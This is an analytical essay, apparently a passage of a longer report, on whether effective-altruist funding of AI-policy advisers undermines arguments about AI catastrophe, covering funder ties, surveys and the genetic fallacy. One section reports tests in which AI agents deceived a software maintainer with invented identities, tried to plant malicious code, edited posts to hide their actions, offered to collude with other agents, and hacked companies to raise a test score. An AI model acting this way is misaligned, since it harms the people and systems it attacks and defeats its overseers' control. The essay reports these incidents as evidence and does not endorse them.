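The capture charge also rests on the funder's connections. In the notice of its $30 million grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and less from the research it funded. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. The foundation thought OpenAI might become "extraordinarily important" if powerful AI arrived within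 20 years, and it wanted a say in how OpenAI behaved.

The notice disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

| Date | Tie | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, with a board seat for Karnofsky until 2021 | $30 million over three years |
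| 2021 | Moskovitz invests in Anthropic's first big funding round | $124 million from all investors |
| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invests in Anthropic | $500 million |
| 2024 | The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sell a stake in Anthropic to repay customers | $884 million |
| Early 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic | Not applicable |
| Early 2025 | Moskovitz and Tuna transfer their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit | Worth billions by November 2026 |

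The 2017 grant gave Open Philanthropy influence over OpenAI but no shares, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. He and Tuna did own shares in Anthropic, but gave them up in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally when the company sold stock to the public. Fortune (2025) gives the dates of Karnofsky's board term and the figures for FTX.

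Moskovitz therefore had a financial interest in Anthropic in 2023, when his foundation's money paid for fellows in the offices of senators who were writing AI policy. The reports of October 2023 were right to raise commercial ties. But it is impossible to tell from his shares alone whether a given policy would have benefited him, since a licence that kept out Anthropic's rivals would have raised their value and a rule that delayed Anthropic's own models would have lowered it.

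After the transfer, he no longer profits personally from the shares, but the nonprofit that holds them still benefits when Anthropic does well. His spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check whether it also pays for work on AI policy.

### What the other sides spent

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. That was 5% more than the year before and about 16 times what Horizon spent on its whole programme in 2023. Meta alone reported more than $24 million in 2024. Specialist AI companies spent much less, but their spending was rising. OpenAI's reported lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000.

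These sums are hard to compare because the technology companies also lobby on taxes, competition law and much else, while Horizon says it takes no policy positions. One adviser in the right office might also matter more than several lobbyists who have to ask for a meeting. The comparison does show that the fellows were not the only possible influence on AI policy.

An opinion article in Compact that is hostile to effective altruism puts the 2025 spending of six grantmakers aligned with the movement at $1.25 billion. Such grantmakers also fund bed nets and animal welfare, so only part of that total could have gone to AI policy.

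By 2026 the biggest political sums came from the AI industry and went to opposing sides. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Those candidates included Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Representative Valerie Foushee, who had signed the 2023 letter to NIST. On the other side, the political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its first target was Bores.

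Leading figures in the AI industry have spent heavily against the people who write rules on catastrophic risk, which would be surprising if those rules simply served large AI companies. Critics could still argue more narrowly that the rules suit Anthropic in particular. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, and a law that made its rivals adopt similar practices would cost Anthropic less than it cost them.

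### Too close to restrain the companies?

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the magazine AI Frontiers published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). It argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and called for "humanists" to take the lead. Trump's officials had made the opposite complaint, that effective altruists wanted to shackle the industry. If Williams is right, groups that depend on the movement's money are likely to favour rules the companies can accept and to avoid calling for a stop to AI development.

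There is some evidence that attention to catastrophe served the large AI companies. Karnofsky led the revision of Anthropic's main safety policy announced in February 2026. Transformer reports that he argued for helping companies to do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. She has an obvious grievance, and the funder may have turned her group down for other reasons. Anthropic's social ties to effective altruism also remain strong. Nearly 30 of its employees registered for an effective-altruist conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

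The money at stake is about to become much larger. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is 16 times the roughly $7 billion Coefficient Giving has directed in its history. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

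TNW, a technology news site, concluded from Berger's interview that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". For example, a nonprofit might campaign for a law to slow Anthropic down while its donors hold Anthropic shares. If the campaign succeeded, the shares would fall and the nonprofit's budget might fall with them, a risk its staff could see without anyone threatening them.

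Nonprofits differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety and two other research groups had no published policy on gifts from the developers' employees. Anthropic's policy is that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations to the kind of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Transformer also has a stake in the subject, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

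Some people with these ties have continued to speak out about AI safety. Moskovitz told *The New York Times* on the day of the share sale that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters that day. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler of Guidelight told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The *Stanford Review* had earlier highlighted Adler's ties to Anthropic's allies. Anthropic replied to the criticism that it was trying to get companies to compete on safety.

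Statements like these require little sacrifice compared with a refused grant, so where the money goes will be better evidence. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and some may never keep their pledges. If the new donors are protecting their company, they should give generously to groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible and almost nothing to groups that want to halt AI development.

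## Was concern about catastrophe confined to the funded network?

By 2023 many AI researchers with no obvious link to effective altruism took the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously, so some critics were wrong to imply that one network had manufactured the fear. An organisation with EA funding did publish the best-known statement, however, and people close to the movement helped with the largest survey. These critics also implied that the fear had no basis in evidence. That was a fairer criticism in 2023 than it is now, because in July 2026 AI agents attacked real companies and a real software project during tests. Those incidents still fall well short of showing that AI could cause human extinction.

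### Who signed the extinction statement?

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, issued the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists a grant of $5.16 million to the centre in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists another $4.03 million in April 2023, the month before the statement. Both grants were for general support, so the records do not show whether the foundation knew about the statement when it made them.

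Open Philanthropy then gave the centre $1.87 million, enough for about a year, to end the relationship, according to *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. The centre had just achieved its greatest success, so ending the relationship then would be odd if the centre had been working to the foundation's orders. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, took part in a programme run by 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation, but has told reporters that he is not an effective altruist, according to the forum post *Dan Hendrycks and EA*.

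The grants helped to pay for the organiser. They do not explain why people who received none of the money agreed to sign. The table sorts some of the leading names in Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* by their ties in 2023:

| Closest tie | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Led an organisation with close EA ties | Dan Hendrycks; Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic |
| Worked at an organisation that had received an Open Philanthropy grant | Yoshua Bengio of Mila; Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI |
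| Worked for another AI company, or had until that month | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind; Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google |
| No obvious tie to EA or an AI company | Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; the Turing Award winners Martin Hellman and Joseph Sifakis; the climate writer Bill McKibben; the legal scholar Laurence Tribe |

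The people in the bottom row had little to gain from the statement, but most were not experts on advanced AI. The company executives knew the technology well but had a commercial reason to describe it as powerful. Hinton and Barto are the most useful witnesses because both were eminent in the field and neither depended on EA money.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed, although he had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

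A signature is also weak evidence of how likely the signatory thinks extinction is. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, then wrote on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had not focused on the word "extinction".

A subtler version of the charge is that people who take no money from a network can still get their beliefs from it. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces concern about AI catastrophe to a few small groups that are older than effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of human-level AI, and the institute turned to the dangers in 2005. Yudkowsky later introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

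Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority only in 2016, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Its money therefore cannot have created the concern about catastrophe, though it helped to spread it. But DeepMind's leaders and the researchers Open Philanthropy later funded seem to have drawn on some of the same sources. Campos and Schiff cite a complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and add that only a minority of people at the early institutes had a background in technical AI research.

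### What AI researchers told surveys

Open letters attract people who agree with them, so a survey that contacts everyone in a field is better evidence of what its researchers think. In the largest such survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They reached 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023 and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk, and offered $50 for taking part.

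Each participant got one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

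Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates.

Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply to the survey by Grace and colleagues, and this kind of self-selection can matter a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to a similar question among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a bias and found none large enough to change their results much, but nobody can be sure what the 85% who did not reply thought.

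Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have put the chance below 10%, those who put it at 10% or more would still make up 6% to 8% of everyone contacted. The lower limit is therefore more than 1,000 published AI researchers, which is too many to dismiss as a funded clique.

The percentages themselves are less reliable. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet the group asked about losing control gave the higher median. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events.

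AI researchers are not especially good forecasters either. Those in the survey thought it would be 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers badly underestimated the speed of progress, but that does not show whether their estimates of the danger were too low or too high.

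The survey had ties to the network. Its lead author works at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and the acknowledgements include William MacAskill, Jaan Tallinn, and Alexander Berger and Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy. These ties could have affected the choice and wording of the questions. They are less likely to have affected the answers, since the researchers took their list of names from published papers and registered their analysis in advance.

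Earlier editions of the survey allow a rough test of whether the money changed researchers' minds. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, participants judged an argument that AI which does nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, and the median answer each time was "about even chance". Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If EA donors had been making researchers more alarmed, these figures should have risen as the donors spent more. However, the field was growing quickly, and sceptical newcomers could have hidden a rise among everyone else.

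However, more than half of respondents thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. False information was the most common worry among the eleven dangers listed, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. About 35% would have felt most optimistic if AI progress slowed down, and 38% if it sped up.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Supporters of the network can read this as a sign that the arguments persuade people who study them. Critics can reply that people study AI safety because they are already worried. Surveying the same researchers before and after they read the main arguments on both sides could help separate these explanations.

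### The public and the companies' employees

By 2026 the worry had spread far beyond researchers. Forlini reported in September that 63% of Americans in a POLITICO poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety had cited another poll, in which 61% of respondents said AI threatened humanity's future. The questions differed, so the two figures do not show whether opinion changed.

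People outside the field have also backed much stronger measures. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, reported that more than 29,000 people had signed it, including Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% wanted work on superhuman AI banned, or suspended until it was proved safe.

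Polls are good evidence that fear of an AI catastrophe is common, but not that it is justified, since most respondents have no special knowledge of AI. The results are also not wholly independent of EA donors. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading a few headlines about catastrophe made people more likely to believe in it, and EA donors have paid for some of the work that produces such headlines. AI companies, films and, more recently, the behaviour of AI systems have also produced them.

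Employees of AI companies know much more. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July 2026, all from people at companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A few days later, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

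The letter's signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could reasonably agree with them, so it would be a mistake to count all the signatories as believers in an AI apocalypse.

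Both nonprofits that supported the letter have links to EA or its funders, and so does Anthropic. The support from Google, Meta and OpenAI is harder to attribute to those ties, especially as Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement. A count of signatures by employer, excluding Anthropic, would measure independent support better than the total does. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it expected the world might one day need to "pace the rate of AI advancement".

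The letter may also have drawn support because it came out one week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The agents, which were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, had also hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. A pause delays an AI company's work and costs it money, so it is better evidence of real concern than a signature.

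### From speculation to incidents

In 2023 critics often objected that the danger was speculative. Levine said this perception was part of the reason the theoretical risks of AI had received too little attention. He defended Open Philanthropy's focus on them by pointing out that pandemics had also seemed theoretical until Covid-19. Critics particularly doubted that an AI system might deceive people, or act against their wishes, to reach a goal they had given it.

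In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute observed AI agents taking unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents running on seven AI models had to find their way through a simulated computer network. Agents took such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Those running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and those running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

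In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

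Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the institute had given it internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and, in some runs, misworded the task so that it seemed impossible by permitted means. The misleading wording does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules when the permitted route was open. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort, so they are not a reliable guide to how often Mythos 5 would do such things elsewhere.

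The institute also could not be certain whether the agent thought the people were real, when it understood that its actions had effects outside the test, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. An agent that thought the whole episode was a game would be less alarming than one that knowingly deceived a real person.

The institute's other results are mixed. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In July the institute had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reported no confirmed case in which any of four leading models sabotaged safety research while working as a coding assistant.

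The evidence for the July incidents does not depend on effective altruists. The institute is a government body with reason to be embarrassed by its mistakes, GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules, and OpenAI disclosed an attack that damaged its reputation. A critic who distrusts everyone with EA funding would still have to explain what happened at Hugging Face.

For AI to cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, a system would have to act against its operators' wishes, people would have to fail to stop it, and the damage would have to be worldwide and permanent. These incidents are good evidence that systems can act against their operators' wishes. They are mixed evidence on whether people can stop such systems, since OpenAI's agents got into two companies but one alert maintainer defeated Mythos 5. They provide almost no evidence about whether the damage could be worldwide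 and permanent.

The agents were also pursuing a narrow aim, completing a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to gain lasting power. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 82% of respondents thought it likely that some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, as these agents did. Of the 11 traits in the survey, seeking power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

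### Informed scepticism

President Trump called the danger a hoax, but the better-informed sceptics accept that AI is advancing quickly and dispute what will follow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a rival species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, restated the position in November 2026, after the incidents and most of that year's advances in mathematics.

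They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. In their example from medicine, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years, and only changes to testing and regulation can shorten them. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs, and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results.

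This matters for catastrophic risk because the fastest disaster scenarios usually assume that AI will soon take over AI research and rapidly improve itself. Narayanan points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. If AI research goes the same way, people will have more time to notice dangerous behaviour and correct it.

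The July incidents expose a gap in this argument. Slow institutions delay uses of AI that need their cooperation, such as developing drugs that require approval, but an agent can attack a company over the internet without anyone's cooperation. Both sets of agents were also still being tested by a developer or a government. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that society should put much more effort into resilience, meaning defences that work even when an AI system misbehaves. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was one such defence, but the institute warned that the margin had been narrow in several cases.

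The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, shares much of this scepticism but thinks the arguments against imminent superintelligence show at most that its believers are wrong about speed and scale. He notes that a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won one that July. He thinks governments should take seriously the possibility that the believers are right, because none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive.

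Narayanan himself favours a limit on what he視 as the most dangerous step, AI building its own successors without human involvement. He argues that people can stay in control while AI does most individual tasks, as long as they remain involved at enough points in the process, but that they could lose control if AI took this step. He considers it a better target for regulation than the computing thresholds in Biden's order.

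## When does the source of an argument count against it?

An adviser's funding is a good reason to put less trust in a warning that rests on the adviser's word. But the argument behind the warning may rest on evidence that other people can examine, so the funding is a poor reason to reject the argument. Politicians who attacked effective altruism often went straight from distrusting the adviser to rejecting the argument.

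### The charge, step by step

Critics rarely set out the whole argument. Written in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe paid for many of the advisers who warned policymakers about one.
2. The donors chose people who would have given that warning whether or not the danger was real.
3. A warning that someone would give either way is no evidence of danger.
4. The advisers' warnings are therefore no evidence of danger.
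5. Policymakers have no other good reason to believe in the danger.
6. So the risk argument should be discounted.

Grant records support the first premise for some of the advisers. The second premise is overstated, though a weaker version is probably true, since a donor can favour worried people without choosing only those whose minds no evidence would change. The third premise is sound.

The fifth premise needs the most defence, but people who make the argument usually don't defend it. Without it, the argument shows only that policymakers should not rely on these advisers' word. By late 2026 the premise was hard to defend, because policymakers could point to the attack on Hugging Face and to the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Neither proves that the danger is real, but both are evidence that doesn't depend on the word of people a donor picked.

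A critic who only wants policymakers to give these advisers' opinions less weight can drop the fifth premise, which makes the argument much stronger.

### When an origin matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of objecting to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The history is irrelevant because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. The White House memo of September 2026 came close to this mistake when it put effective altruists' concern for shrimp beside their views on AI.

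Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Genetic Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, that an argument's origins sometimes matter. People who can't work out the best chess move trust the computer Deep Blue because they understand how it searches for moves. Similarly, someone who can't evaluate an argument about AI has to ask how the person making it reached that view.

The source of a claim can fairly count against it when the claim is testimony, meaning that listeners have to take it on someone's word. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Who pays an adviser is evidence about interests and biases, and a listener has to weigh it against the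 other four kinds.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, recommends asking how much a critic wants to conclude from a personal attack. The critic may want people to reject the argument outright, or only to give its proponent less credibility when they weigh all the evidence. In one of Walton's examples, a parent who smokes tells a child that smoking is unhealthy. The child can reasonably question the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to dismiss the advice as worthless.

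A debunking argument makes the stronger claim that the adviser's own belief is unjustified. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives it two premises: something explains why a person holds a belief, and it has no connection with whether the belief is true. Both would hold for a belief someone formed by tossing a coin.

The first premise is hard to satisfy because the cause must leave no room for good reasons to have played a part in the belief. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that casts no doubt on relativity. A grant that lets someone study AI full-time could likewise contribute to their beliefs without casting doubt on them. Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, and an unjustified belief can still be true.

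People can also apply this kind of test to themselves. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) imagines a participant in an experiment who finds some data on pet therapy convincing. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden images to make half of the participants misread the data. The participant should now be less confident, because they have evidence of a 50% chance that they misread the data, beyond the general possibility of error that everyone faces.

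Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means the reason cannot rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. An effective altruist therefore can't answer the charge by saying that donors happened to pick people who had seen the truth about AI. A critic also can't assume that the danger is a hoax and conclude that only money could explain belief in it.

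White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more doubtful about such challenges. As Vavova describes his view, a belief's awkward origin counts against it only because of something else, such as disagreement among people with the same evidence. If an adviser first heard about AI risk at an effective-altruist club, that would matter because equally informed people who spent those years elsewhere came to different conclusions. AI researchers already knew they disagreed about the risk, so on White's view the funding reports gave them little new reason for doubt.

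### What one warning is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how large the discount should be. The figures are invented, because nobody has measured how often either kind of adviser raises false alarms.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious risk is real. An independent adviser has a 70% chance of warning about the risk if it is real and a 20% chance if it is not. In 1,000 such cases, the risk is real in 100, and the adviser warns in 70 of those. The adviser raises a false alarm in 180 of the other 900. Of these 250 warnings, 70 are correct, so a listener who hears one should raise the estimate from 10% to 28%.

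Now suppose a donor chose the adviser for being worried about the risk. This adviser would warn with probability 0.95 if the risk is real and 0.8 if it is not. The same 1,000 cases now produce 95 correct warnings and 720 false alarms, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 12% (95 out of 815).

A listener who started at 10%, moved to 28% after hearing the adviser, and then found out how the donor chose the adviser should therefore come back down to about 12%. This cancels roughly nine-tenths of the increase. Learning how the adviser was chosen gives the listener no reason to go below 10%.

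Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) uses the example of the Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Because the toy is right about half the time, learning that someone relied on it removes a reason to believe them but gives no reason to believe the opposite. Similarly, an adviser's warning should lower the listener's estimate of the danger only if the adviser is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, which would be a much stranger failing than bias.

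On the same figures, the listener's estimate should fall to just under 3% if the adviser chosen for being worried gives no warning, but only to 4% if the independent adviser gives none. So if donors did pick Horizon's fellows for their worries, the sceptical essays that some fellows reportedly published deserve more weight than similar essays by other people.

### Ten advisers and one funder

A committee that hears the same warning from ten advisers may think it has ten pieces of evidence. How much it really has depends on how the advisers got there:

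| Ten advisers who all warn | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| Independent of each other and of the donor | More than 99.99% |
| Chosen for concern, but each judges the evidence separately | 38% |
| Chosen for concern, and all repeat one judgement | 12% |

Each independent warning multiplies the odds that the risk is real by 3.5 (0.7 divided by 0.2), while a warning from an adviser chosen for being concerned about the risk multiplies them by only about 1.2. Ten chosen advisers therefore raise the listener's estimate less than two independent ones, who would raise it to 58%. Nobody should take the 58% literally, because even advisers who share no funder have usually read the same research.

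The 38% is also too high if the chosen advisers share blind spots. Advisers selected by one funder are likely to have similar training and know each other's work, so they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the other nine add nothing to what the first said. Goldman's example is a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever the guru believes.

Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that experts who lack independence can still add something. The table supports that objection, because advisers who share a funder but can still catch each other's errors raise the estimate well above 12%. But the committee usually can't tell which of the bottom two rows applies.

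The number of advisers also depends on the donor's budget. With twice the money, a donor could fund 20 worried advisers in Washington even if the risk were no greater.

This gives critics a legitimate way to use facts about funding, though it can look like the genetic fallacy. People sometimes argue that so many experts would not be worried unless there was something to worry about. That argument treats a real danger as the best explanation for the worry, so by Klement's reasoning a critic may reply that something else explains it better. If the reply succeeds, the argument from numbers fails, though the danger may still exist. Donors' money is a plausible explanation for the number of worried advisers in Congress, but a poor one for why Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Barto signed the extinction statement.

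### What a listener can check

A source's possible bias is a reason to trust that person's word less, so it stops mattering when the listener no longer has to rely on their word. Suppose a policy fellow tells a senator that an AI agent tried to plant malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The senator's staff can read the institute's own report of the incident. Once they have, who pays the fellow is irrelevant to whether they should accept this premise.

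Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a layperson's belief. The layperson may be able to judge the premises and see that they support the conclusion. If not, the layperson can only infer from how the expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject better than an opponent does. Bias matters much more in the second case.

Laypeople can seldom check all of an expert's argument. Goldman expects much of it to consist of "esoteric" statements, whose truth an outsider can't assess. A legislative aide can confirm that an incident happened but cannot easily judge whether today's methods of controlling AI will work on far more capable systems. The discount is therefore largest on the questions for which Congress borrows specialists.

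An office can still reduce its dependence on one adviser by asking an expert with different funding to check the difficult premises, or by having two opponents answer each other. Goldman thinks an expert shows some sign of superior knowledge by repeatedly rebutting the other side's evidence when the other side doesn't rebut theirs. He warns that polished debaters can give the same impression without knowing more.

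Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying and can be a good reason to investigate, but does not justify giving the belief up. A senator who discovers that a worried donor paid for a fellow will often be in this position, and should have someone else test the fellow's claims before accepting or dismissing them.

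### Buying belief or choosing believers

If a donor pays people to adopt an opinion, the money explains why they hold it, so a debunking argument, which casts doubt on a belief by pointing to its cause, may work. When a donor funds people who already hold the opinion, the money explains only why policymakers hear from them and not from others. It doesn't make their reasons any better or worse.

Funding can distort a debate even if every participant is honest. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, use medical history and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a scientific community without corrupting any of its members. This can happen when researchers use different methods and the field rewards success.

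Zócalo Public Square, an online magazine, retells one of their examples. Irregular heartbeats often precede heart attacks, so in the 1970s researchers began testing drugs to suppress them. A company could fund the researchers whose methods were most likely to favour its product. Some of the drugs made heartbeats more regular, but a large trial later found that they increased deaths.

The evidence suggests that the AI policy advisers were more likely chosen for views they already held than paid to adopt them. Open Philanthropy's early calls for fellows sought people who already had an interest or experience in the subject, and Paul Christiano's work on AI safety long predated his government post. But someone may also join a programme with sincere worries about AI, begin to doubt them, and keep quiet for fear of losing the next grant. Comparing what fellows wrote before, during and after their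 funding would help show how often this happens.

The distinction matters less to the listener than it might seem. The adviser in the example, who warns with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8, could be a paid advocate or an honest pessimist, and the warning would raise the listener's estimate to about 12% in either case.

The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. A ban on paying for opinions would stop a donor who buys them, but not one who looks for people who already agree. To offset the second donor's influence, an office would need to hear from advisers chosen by someone else.

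### The best case for the critics

Critics do not need to show that any adviser said anything false. An article on History News Network argues that the deeper bias in science lies in which questions researchers pursue, because there are endless questions and limited money to answer them. Bravo and Elliott's *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility* counts distraction among the ways company funding shapes research agendas. For example, a tobacco company could pay for accurate studies of air pollution and lung disease that still leave the public underestimating the danger of smoking.

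*Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) cites an example of how selection can mislead even when nobody falsifies anything. Opower, an energy conservation programme, first ran randomised trials at 10 sites chosen by the sponsoring company. The results significantly overstated the average effect at the next 101 sites.

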